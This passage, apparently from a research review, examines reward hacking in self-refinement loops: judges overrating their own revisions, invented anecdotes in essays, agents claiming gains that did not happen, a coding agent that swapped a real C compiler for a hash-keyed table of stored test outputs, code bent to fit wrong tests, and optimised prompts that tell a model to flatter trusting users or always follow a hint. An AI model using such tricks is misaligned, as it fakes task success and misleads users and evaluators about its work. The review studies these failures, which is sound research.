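With GPT-3.5, the loop's judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores, so the gap mentioned earlier opened up during refinement, as the judge's scores rose and the annotators' stalled and then fell. The judge without the history stayed close to the annotators throughout. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, because it happens within a conversation and doesn't change the model's weights. (They note that Alexander Pan and others use the term for harmful side effects,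 such as tweets that become more toxic as a model revises them for engagement.)

The annotators' scores agreed strongly with those of the GPT-3.5 judge only on conventions, where both rose steadily. On the other items, the annotators' scores stopped rising after the first round or fell. GPT-4 showed less of this hacking, and the annotators' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

### What the revisions looked like

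In one published example, GPT-4 began with a general essay about happiness. The judge scored it 6 on most items and asked for personal anecdotes. By the second revision, GPT-4 had invented a lonely semester at college, and most scores rose to 9. It then invented a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who had "learned to dance in the rain", and every score rose to 10.

In a real application, these stories would be lies. The annotators couldn't have known the stories were invented, since each annotator saw only one version. They may have scored GPT-4's later essays higher partly because of the invented material, which would make GPT-4 look safer in this experiment than it was.

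In the GPT-3.5 example, about a student who leads a choral speaking team, most of the later changes add general statements about leadership. In the third round, the model returned the essay unchanged, despite an instruction to make real edits. The judge still lowered the essay's detail score from 9 to 7 and its depth score from 9 to 8. Single scores are evidently noisy, and the averages are more informative.

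The published examples also include a score for originality, which isn't one of the rubric's four items, so the models and the annotators may not have used quite the same rubric.

The loop also had no way to stop early or reject a revision. The judge had to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author had to act on them. Constant rewriting alone may therefore have caused some of the decline in GPT-3.5's essays. A comparison loop that revised without any scores could have tested this, but the experiment did not include one.

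### Why shared history might matter

For GPT-3.5, the gap between the loop's judge and the annotators depended on how much history each role saw:

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge have the same blind spots because they are the same model. The author would then drift towards essays that it overrates, and the judge would overrate them too. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the judge without the history was also the same model and its scores stayed close to the annotators'. The author and judge were also the same model in all four settings, yet a clear gap appeared in only two.

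They also propose that as a shared conversation grows, both roles misread the rubric in the same way, because the instructions that distinguish them become a smaller part of what the model reads. That would explain why three shared rounds had a greater effect than one, but not why the gap shrank when one role saw more rounds and the other still saw one. An explanation based only on the judge's history, for instance that the judge gives credit for following its advice, has a similar problem, because the judge saw three rounds in two of the settings but the gap was clear in only one.

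The pattern may also be partly due to chance. In each setting, the average human score for a round comes from only 23 essays, and a gap can be statistically significant in one setting and not in another even if the true gaps are equal. The experiment also tested only two models, both now old, on one task. A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication with human raters and current models.

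### Newer tests of the judge's context

More recent work supports the general point that a model's judgement depends on what comes earlier in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5. In one task, a model wrote a fix for a software problem and rated how likely the fix was to be correct. The researchers ran tests to see whether the fix worked.

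When the model rated its fixes in a fresh conversation, where they appeared as text from a user, it scored the working fix above the broken one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. Ratings rose most for broken fixes, which is the worst error for a refinement loop because those fixes need more work.

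In a related test with insecure code, telling the model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had just written the code it was rating, and much weaker when another model had written it. So neither a statement of authorship nor the layout of the conversation seems to be enough to produce the full effect.

This differs somewhat from the essay experiment, where the judge's prompt presented each essay as a college student's work. Khullar and colleagues also studied single ratings, not repeated rounds of revision.

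In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session, with the first review visible, scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh review.

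This suggests that having an earlier review in the model's context may do more harm than having the writing process there. The evidence is weak, however, because repeated and single reviews in the original session did not differ significantly in the run that Song tested, and Song excluded another run after failing to confirm that its records were the model's real output.

A wrong answer can also mislead a judge that could have worked out the right one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied judging without a reference answer, in a setting where a model trains on the judge's verdicts. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the other one. Answering first would not have helped this much if the judge had simply lacked the same knowledge as the model that wrote the answer.

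### Self-bias over ten rounds

*Perils of Self-Feedback* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures how far models overrate their own work as refinement continues. Its measure, self-bias, is in effect the average proxy gap when a model scores its own output.

They ran up to ten rounds with six models on mathematics, translation, and writing a passage that had to include about 30 given concepts. For translation, they mostly used BLEURT, rescaled to match human scores, as the measure of true quality. One graduate student also marked the errors in the first and last Yoruba-to-English translations from three of the models. A score of 0 means no errors, and −25 is the worst possible.

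| Model | Model's own score, before and after | Human score, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.1 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 8.4 → 17.6 |

After ten rounds, all three models rated their translations as nearly perfect, but the human scores had hardly changed. (The paper gives Gemini's starting gap as 9.62, which doesn't match the two scores it reports.)

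Random scoring errors would produce the same growing gap even if the models did not come to favour their own work more strongly. This loop accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up, so the score could never fall, and revisions that the model overrated by chance were more likely to be accepted. This effect is known as the winner's curse. The essay loop kept every revision, so this kind of selection can't explain its inflated scores.

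In another test by Xu and colleagues, three open models used best-of-n selection on translations, each choosing the candidate it scored highest. For LLaMA2-7B, the self-bias of the chosen translation rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

The paper's best evidence that models prefer their own style comes from a test with no selection. A separate translation system wrote 100 translations, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each rephrased them. The rephrased versions got lower BLEURT scores, but the models rated them as improvements. Prometheus had similarly favoured translations it selected, but here the models supplied the wording themselves.

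Refinement did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by an automatic metric. In the concept-writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's passages that included every concept rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. The model's own estimate rose faster, so its self-bias grew even as its output improved.

In translation, BLEURT scores improved steadily for all the models tested when they received external feedback on their errors from InstructScore. However, InstructScore had access to the human reference translation, and BLEURT compares the output with the same reference, so some of the gain may come from moving closer to the reference's wording.

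### Choosing among its own answers

A model that judges itself can improve its output only if it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. The benefit of choosing is

difference = average score of the chosen answers − average score of randomly picked answers

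A positive difference means the model's choice was better than chance. Only two of the 56 tests showed a statistically significant benefit. (The paper counts 56, although its results table has only 55.) Both were in trivia, where LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5's from 67.1% to 69.2%. In mathematics, choosing lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-70B's chat version from 42.5% to 36.6%.

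Jiang and colleagues compare models' ability to generate answers with their ability to discriminate among them, and conclude that models are not reliably better at the second. But the benefit of choosing among answers also depends on how much the answers differ. GPT-4-turbo was right 93.6% of the time in mathematics, so choosing could have added at most 6.4 points, and it added 0.7. Choosing slightly improved the results of most of the strongest models on nearly every task, which suggests that the ability was improving.

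Models were also much better at choosing among answers when the wrong ones were obviously wrong. In one variation, the researchers multiplied or divided the wrong answers to mathematics problems by 100, and every model they tested improved. This helps little late in a refinement loop, when the versions tend to be similar.

The researchers also repeated several of the Self-Refine tasks and asked each model to compare its revised output with the previous version. The models preferred the revision only about 54% of the time. In one task, which asked for sentences containing certain keywords, the revisions mostly made the text longer, and the task's score rose even when the model ignored the feedback. In another, which asked for more readable code, the revisions mainly lengthened the variable names.

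These small preferences are consistent with the essay experiment, where GPT-3.5 overrated the revisions only when it could see the history. According to *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2025), models such as ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek can also waver between answers when they try to correct themselves without outside help, even on simple factual questions.

### Agents that mistake activity for progress

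An agent that works for days without supervision may also have to judge whether its work is achieving anything. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a web service whose agent ran for six weeks and approved its own work based on the analysis it produced. The agent accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow.

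Since one case can't establish the cause, Park and Choi built a controlled version. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, and a simulation calculated how many users would join based on four features: a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent couldn't access the simulation.

One experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first accepted the agent's claim that the change was an improvement. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up figures. The third kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each method had three runs of six changes, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

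| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that did not raise sign-ups | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's verdict | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after each of its 54 changes, but 56% of them did not help. This is not very surprising, because the agent's task was to make improvements and it could not measure the results. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added social proof, an email box and a customer testimonial, which lowered sign-ups to 91, but it still reported further gains.

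The stronger model was more selective, but it kept 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected about 38% of those that did. Park and Choi then gave it a task with five requirements that it could check in the files, such as a form with an email field, and it made no mistakes. The approach that trusted the agent's claims still kept changes that achieved nothing half the time. Using a separate, stronger judge therefore helped most when the judge could check the evidence of success directly.

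The exact error rates mean little outside this simulation. The study used one agent model and three runs per method, and the researchers chose how much each website feature affected sign-ups. With different settings, the testimonials might have helped. No judge could have known the simulation's rules from the files alone, so the experiment provides more evidence about the effects of missing information than about favouritism.

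The study measured simulated sign-ups, which were themselves only a proxy. Sign-ups rose when the agent removed the email-verification step, and the study counted this as a real improvement. The stronger model had rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, which is a sensible reason for a real business to reject it.

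## When passing tests is the score

In the website experiment, the stronger model made no mistakes when it could check each requirement in the files. Tests give a coding agent a similar check, but an agent that revises its code until it passes every visible test may still produce a program that is far from working.

### How an agent searches for a passing program

A coding agent usually works inside two loops. In the inner loop, the agent edits and tests its code repeatedly until it submits a version. The outer loop then scores that version, typically by the share of visible tests it passes, and selects which version the agent should develop next.

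Zhao and colleagues compared three outer loops in SpecBench. The Ralph loop is a single chain in which each round continues from the latest version. Autoresearch is also a single chain, but it keeps the best version so far. AIDE grows a tree of versions. The agent writes several separate drafts, then debugs or improves the promising ones, so it can abandon a dead end and go back to an older version.

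Suppose three successive versions pass 60%, 75% and 70% of the visible tests. The Ralph loop would continue from the 70% version and Autoresearch from the 75% version. AIDE could continue from the 75% version or start a fresh draft. With Autoresearch and AIDE, the visible tests therefore both show the agent what to fix and determine which version is kept.

### Thirty programs and two sets of tests

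SpecBench, released in May 2026, has 30 tasks (the paper's full list has 31). In each one, an agent writes a complete program from a specification. The smallest is a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of 110,000 lines.

SpecBench measures reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Each visible test checks one feature of the specification, and the hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

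Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, using models including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Every frontier agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones.

The gap also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of results exceed, rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. On that trend, it would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

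Some of the trend may arise because the visible tests cover the larger programs more thinly. The JSON parser has 45 visible tests, or one for every 33 lines of the reference version, while the kernel has only 36, or about one for every 3,000 lines. Larger programs also have many more combinations of features that can go wrong. Going from 10 features to 40 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 780. The gap would probably grow with size even if the agent made an honest attempt at the whole specification.

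The choice of outer loop mattered less than the model, and more search did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect of more search depends on how well the visible tests match real use. If the tests mainly reward finishing separate features, more search can leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

The ranking of search methods can also change with how much searching each one does. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three methods on five optimisation tasks with many combinations of fresh starts and revisions. On one task, the method that was worst with a single start was best with 40. On another, the best number of revisions was well below the usual number, and the extra computing would have been better used on new starts.

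### The compiler that became a lookup table

The most extreme case in SpecBench comes from a task to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. During an AIDE search, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

Later in the same search, Codex found a way to avoid compiling anything. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" then computed a hash of the source code it was given, a short value that changes if even one character of the source does. It looked up the hash in the table and produced instructions that would print the stored output.

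This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was 44 points higher.

The agent invented the exploit, a lookup table, but the selection rule passed over the better program, a real compiler. This loss was avoidable because the compiler was still in the search tree, and testing both on a handful of new C programs would have revealed the difference. The Ralph loop doesn't prevent this either, because it would have continued from the lookup table if that was the latest version.

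### Does a gap mean reward hacking?

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare in SpecBench. Far more often, features worked separately but not together. In the database task, agents tended to write separate code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering. Each piece passed its own tests, but the grouping code couldn't access columns created by a join, so queries that used both failed. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

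Zhao and colleagues accept that this is not deliberate, but they count it as reward hacking because the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. An agent that had implemented the specification would pass both the visible and the hidden tests. In their view, a program that passes only the visible tests has been shaped by those tests and not by what the user asked for.

The weak point in this argument, mentioned earlier, is that ordinary errors in combining features produce the same gap. The paper attributes some of its other results to combinations that are "genuinely difficult to implement", which is ordinary failure. One way to separate the two explanations would be to have agents work from the specification without any tests. If their programs did as well on the hidden tests as the other agents' programs, the visible tests would not be what held those other agents back.

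A small gap does not guarantee quality either. On the compiler task, programs that did not work at all had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests. The median gap for AIDE runs on this task was 55 points.

The researchers also tested a compiler that nobody had optimised for SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had written its 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a large public collection of GCC tests to develop it. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, which a C compiler should reject. The GCC collection contained only valid programs, so nothing in the compiler's development had checked whether it rejected invalid ones.

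Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that gaps come from the structure of a test suite, even when people supervise the work. That seems right, but the example also shows two problems with the measurement. Of the task's 299 hidden tests, 61 check whether the compiler rejects invalid code. The paper describes the visible tests as covering features such as arithmetic and pointers, so these 61 tests require more than combining those features. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected invalid code would have a gap of about 20 points.

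The other problem is that 150 of the hidden tests come from the GCC collection that guided the compiler's development, so they were not hidden. The compiler passes that whole collection. Without those 150 tests, its hidden score would fall to about 66% and the gap would double.

Reading the code may work better than running more tests for finding deliberate cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the expected answers or edit the test files. An LLM judge that examined the results was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Codex and Claude Code both cheated explicitly in some runs. Hidden tests are still the better way to measure how well a program works, whether or not its faults come from cheating.

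Correct code can fail a hidden test. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which agents fix real software problems. Their tests come from the original developer's fix and can check for details that the task never mentions. Two LLM judges flagged the tasks where the tests seemed to do this. When Aggarwal relaxed the tests on those tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed.

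Looking up a fix is a kind of cheating that leaves no gap between visible and hidden test scores, because the fix passes both sets of tests. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis published by the coding-tool company Cursor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro used a fix the model had looked up instead of working one out. Jain also argues that smarter models are becoming more resourceful at this, so the smaller gaps of stronger models in SpecBench don't necessarily mean that they cheat less in general.

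### Adding harder tests to the visible set

If the visible tests are too simple, the obvious remedy is to add better ones. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two steps, keeping the hidden tests the same. They first gave the agent some tests that combined features, then added more tests about as difficult as the hidden ones.

The tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, which the researchers attribute to the agent struggling with conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. The researchers conclude that richer tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the information, and can backfire when the combinations are too hard for it.

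The database result is smaller than it sounds, because that task has only 11 hidden tests. Each is worth nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests in a typical run. The gap between visible and hidden scores is also an awkward measure for this experiment, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score and narrow the gap even if the program is no better. For example, the gap halves if the visible score falls from 100% to 80% while the hidden score stays at 60%.

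The additional tests are also increasingly written by models. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, to write checks from a specification. None produced checks that were faithful to the specification on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that required more than the specification did. An agent that refines its code against such checks will receive incorrect feedback.

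### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

Before SpecBench, the same group studied how the problem develops over a long search. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each revised programs for 100 steps using a tree search. The group counted reward hacking whenever the visible score rose above the starting program's but the real objective did not improve.

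Forty-three tasks came from KernelBench. A kernel is a small program that performs one mathematical operation on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed when it ran by itself, and the real objective was the speed of training a whole neural network with the kernel installed. The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. The agent could see its score on a few examples, and the real objective was its score on the full set.

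By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100. The researchers suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements and that later steps increasingly select exploits.

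Some of these exploits were fairly obvious. For example, a kernel can run faster by not calculating gradients, but a network needs those numbers in order to learn. A kernel can also be tuned to a few input sizes and fail on the rest.

However, the KernelBench figure probably includes many honest improvements too small to detect. If an operation takes a fraction f of the training time and a new kernel makes it s times as fast, training as a whole speeds up by a factor of

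1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If an operation takes 2% of the total time, a kernel twice as fast gives an overall speedup of only 1.01 times. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a 1% gain, and the study would then count a real but unimportant improvement as reward hacking. The ALE-Bench figure doesn't have this problem, since both scores measure the same thing on different examples. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), another study of similar searches, also found that two of the four systems it examined overfitted the visible tests on at least 30% of the ALE problems.

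The group also tested a remedy called retrospection. From time to time, the model reviewed the code changes and scores from its own search and assessed whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If its answer was yes, a warning went into the prompts for later steps. The tests and the selection rule stayed the same. The table gives the share of optimisations that counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

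| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score had the largest effect on both benchmarks, but it reduced hacking on one and increased it on the other. It is also hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should help with kernels when 10% and 20% do not. Until someone repeats the experiment, the good results are weak grounds for relying on retrospection, which, like other self-feedback, gives the model no new information about the real objective.

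### Revising correct code to fit wrong tests

So far the visible tests have been correct, if incomplete. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when some of them are wrong. They took 184 programming-contest problems with four visible tests each and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each problem. If the correct outputs for two inputs were 5 and 8, the tests now listed 8 and 5. They did not change the hidden tests, which determined whether a program was correct.

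The model wrote a program and then revised it up to eight times. After each version, it saw one visible test the program had failed. A correct program fails only the two wrong tests, so once the model had solved the problem, all the feedback it received was false and the right response was to leave the program unchanged.

| Model | First program correct | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
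| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 26.7% | 25.0% |

Every model did worse after revising. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance fell almost steadily, although it improved from round to round when the tests were correct. GPT-5 went back and forth, changing a correct program to satisfy a wrong test and often undoing the change when that made the program fail a correct test.

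One published example is a program that checks whether a number is prime. A wrong test required 0 to count as prime, and the model added a line to satisfy it, with the comment "Special-case per feedback: input 0 should yield True". An earlier wrong test had already led the model to stop treating 2 as prime in the same program.

Another problem is about a shopper who can steal items from his trolley while the checkout assistant scans others. In one test, scanning took no time, so he could steal nothing and had to pay the full 111. The test's expected output was 0, which was wrong. The model's original program handled this case correctly, but the revision removed that code and let the shopper leave without going through the checkout.

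Chen and colleagues use "hard coding" for changes like the one for 0, and "semantic drifting" for changes like the one to the shop, where the new program solves a different problem. Another category covers programs that still address the original problem but contain a rule made up to fit the wrong test. The researchers labelled 50 cases by hand, and after GPT-5 agreed with them on 47, it sorted all the cases. For most models, semantic drifting was the most common type, at 40–70% of cases. It is also harder to notice in a review than a special case for one input, because the altered code can look like a sensible program.

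The models did this openly, as the comment about 0 shows. They gave the test more weight than the problem statement as evidence of what the user wanted. That can be reasonable when a specification is vague, but it is hard to defend here because the definition of a prime number is precise.

COBALT trains models to revise code. It made them better at revising when the tests were correct, but also more likely to follow wrong tests. For Qwen3 8B, the number of revisions that fitted the code to a wrong test rose from 229 to 855 after training. Adding wrong tests to the training data cut that number to 85, and the share of correct programs then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions instead of falling.

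The researchers warn that such training can make a model too reluctant to accept feedback, but the evidence for this is thin. On a separate set of problems with correct tests, Qwen3 8B's final score was 37.4%, compared with 38.0% when its training had included no wrong tests. R1-Distill 8B's score rose by about a point.

Half the tests in this experiment were wrong, which is an unusually high share, but faulty tests are common in practice. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The faults it found include tests that require details missing from the prompt, tests that pass incomplete fixes, and prompts that contradict the tests.

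### What newer models do

The models in these experiments date from 2025 and early 2026. Their successors write much better code, but tests they can see still make their work look better than it is. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task. They could test their work on the cases provided, but hidden cases determined the final score.

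Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 54.6%, where 100% is the estimated best result possible with current technology. Every model scored lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, by 18 points on average. The models also predicted their own scores on the hidden cases and overestimated them by an average of 21 points, roughly what one would expect if they had assumed they would score as well on the hidden cases as on the provided ones.

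Like the gap in SpecBench, the 18 points do not directly measure gaming. Some tasks deliberately use hidden conditions that differ from the provided ones, so even a sound design may do worse under them. Outright cheating seems to have been rare. Cole and colleagues scored an attempt as zero if the model had intentionally cheated and its submission included the exploit, which changed the result of only eight of 2,912 attempts. But they had already removed many opportunities to cheat, which they found by telling agents to get high scores without doing the work.

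Two other results are more favourable to refinement. The researchers ran six of the models with time limits between 1/128 of the full limit and the full limit, and every model's hidden score rose with more time. Continued work on the provided cases therefore produced better designs, although a gap remained between visible and hidden scores. The visible scores also helped in choosing among finished attempts. For the seven strongest models, picking the best of eight attempts by hidden score would add 14 to 18 points to the average, and picking by the agent's own scores during development kept about half of that gain.

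Agents often have to write their own tests because nobody supplies any. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied this with ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agent never learned the results.

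The agents tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, but work that passed was only slightly less likely to contain a mistake. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of whole chains of requests. Most of that drop came from building on undetected mistakes. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it.

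Reviewing the code did not solve the problem, because models asked whether a finished piece of work was correct were right only 53% of the time. A little outside information did help. When the agent was told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked before, by 3 to 9 points.

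## When the prompt is refined instead of the answer

The wrong tests in the COBALT experiment led models to spoil one program at a time. When a loop revises a prompt that a system will reuse, one wrong label can affect every later answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this happening in a production system for reviewing contracts. A data bug had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the scorer counted this as a mistake. The optimiser, a second model that rewrites the reviewing model's prompt to raise its score, then deleted the tax rules.

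Anyone who read the new prompt could at least have noticed the deletion. How much reading the prompt helps depends on how often exploits are visible in it and whether a reader can predict what it will do.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, the prompt optimiser mentioned earlier, is short for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems with one or more prompts. With a single prompt, it works as follows:

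1. GEPA splits the developer's example tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. It puts the starting prompt, or seed, into a pool and scores it on every validation task.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool, and a model uses that prompt to do a small batch of feedback tasks.
3. A second model reads the prompt, the answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. It reflects on what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
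4. The first model repeats the batch with the revised prompt. If the average score has not risen, GEPA discards the revision.
5. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on the validation tasks.
6. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA chooses from the Pareto frontier, which here means the prompts that achieve the best score on at least one validation task, minus any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. The more tasks a prompt leads, the more likely GEPA is to pick it. Some invented scores:

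| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

GEPA would pick A three times out of four and B once. It would never pick C, even though C has a higher average than B, because B scores best on task 4 and C doesn't beat A on any task. In a test on four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt. The rule will also keep a prompt that exploits the metric on only one kind of task.

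GEPA uses the same metric for every decision. Validation can reveal that a prompt is overfitted to the feedback tasks, but a prompt that exploits a flaw in the metric will score well on both the feedback and validation sets.

Validation scores are also somewhat inflated, because GEPA returns whichever prompt scored highest. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation tasks and 5.2 on test tasks. Of the 12 that improved on validation, three got worse on the test. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a sharper reversal with another optimiser, SkillOpt, from a gain of 15.6 points on validation to a loss of 3.2 on the test.

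Tuning a prompt on few examples can make it much worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, while the seed prompt scored 62.4%. The reflection step is one likely cause. *HALLMARK* (2026) points out that a model reading about individual failures can easily write details of the dataset into the prompt.

### Three settings with a flawed reward

Overfitting to examples is a well-known problem with a standard test. Biddulph and Carroll instead studied flawed metrics by running GEPA in three settings where they had deliberately built in the flaw. The proxy reward and the true reward both run from 0 to 1.

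| Setting | Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which hint at a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there is one, otherwise the correct answer | Always the correct answer |
| Sycophancy | Reply to a user with a delusional idea, whose past chats show trust in AI or scepticism | Agreement with trusting users, a sensible reply to sceptical ones | A sensible reply to everyone |
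| Word chain | Link two words through common phrases, then list reasons each link might be invalid | A short chain that an LLM judge accepts after reading the whole reply | The average of the judge's score without the commentary and a score for genuine self-criticism |

In the word-chain setting, a model might link "deep" to "nowhere" through "down", using the phrases "deep down" and "down nowhere". If its critique accurately said that "down nowhere" is not a standard phrase, the judge might reject the chain. The model can score higher by calling both links valid.

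Qwen3-30B-A3B performed the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each served in turn as the optimiser. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also trained the Qwen model on the same proxy rewards with reinforcement learning.

The hacking rate was the share of replies that used the exploit when it was available. For the replies that did, an LLM judge checked whether the exploit was stated in words. With GEPA, the judge read the system prompt. Reinforcement learning leaves no new prompt, so there the judge read the reasoning that the model wrote before each reply. Two people checked 120 of these decisions and agreed with 88% of them.

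### How openly the prompts described the exploits

The prompts with the highest proxy rewards were very open about it:

| Setting | What the prompt told the model to do | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (answer in fake grading code) | Choose the answer in the code, whatever the facts | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Hinted questions (black square beside an answer) | Choose the option with the square | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
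| Sycophancy | Validate trusting users' beliefs and never debunk them | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chain | Call every link valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The low true rewards for hinted questions follow from the design, since a model that always follows the hint gets half the questions wrong. The word-chain result is more informative. A hacking rate of 92% means a self-criticism score of about 0.08, so a true reward of 0.24 implies that the judge gave the chains about 0.40 without their commentary, compared with 0.63 with it. The confident wording seems to have contributed more than a third of that 0.63.

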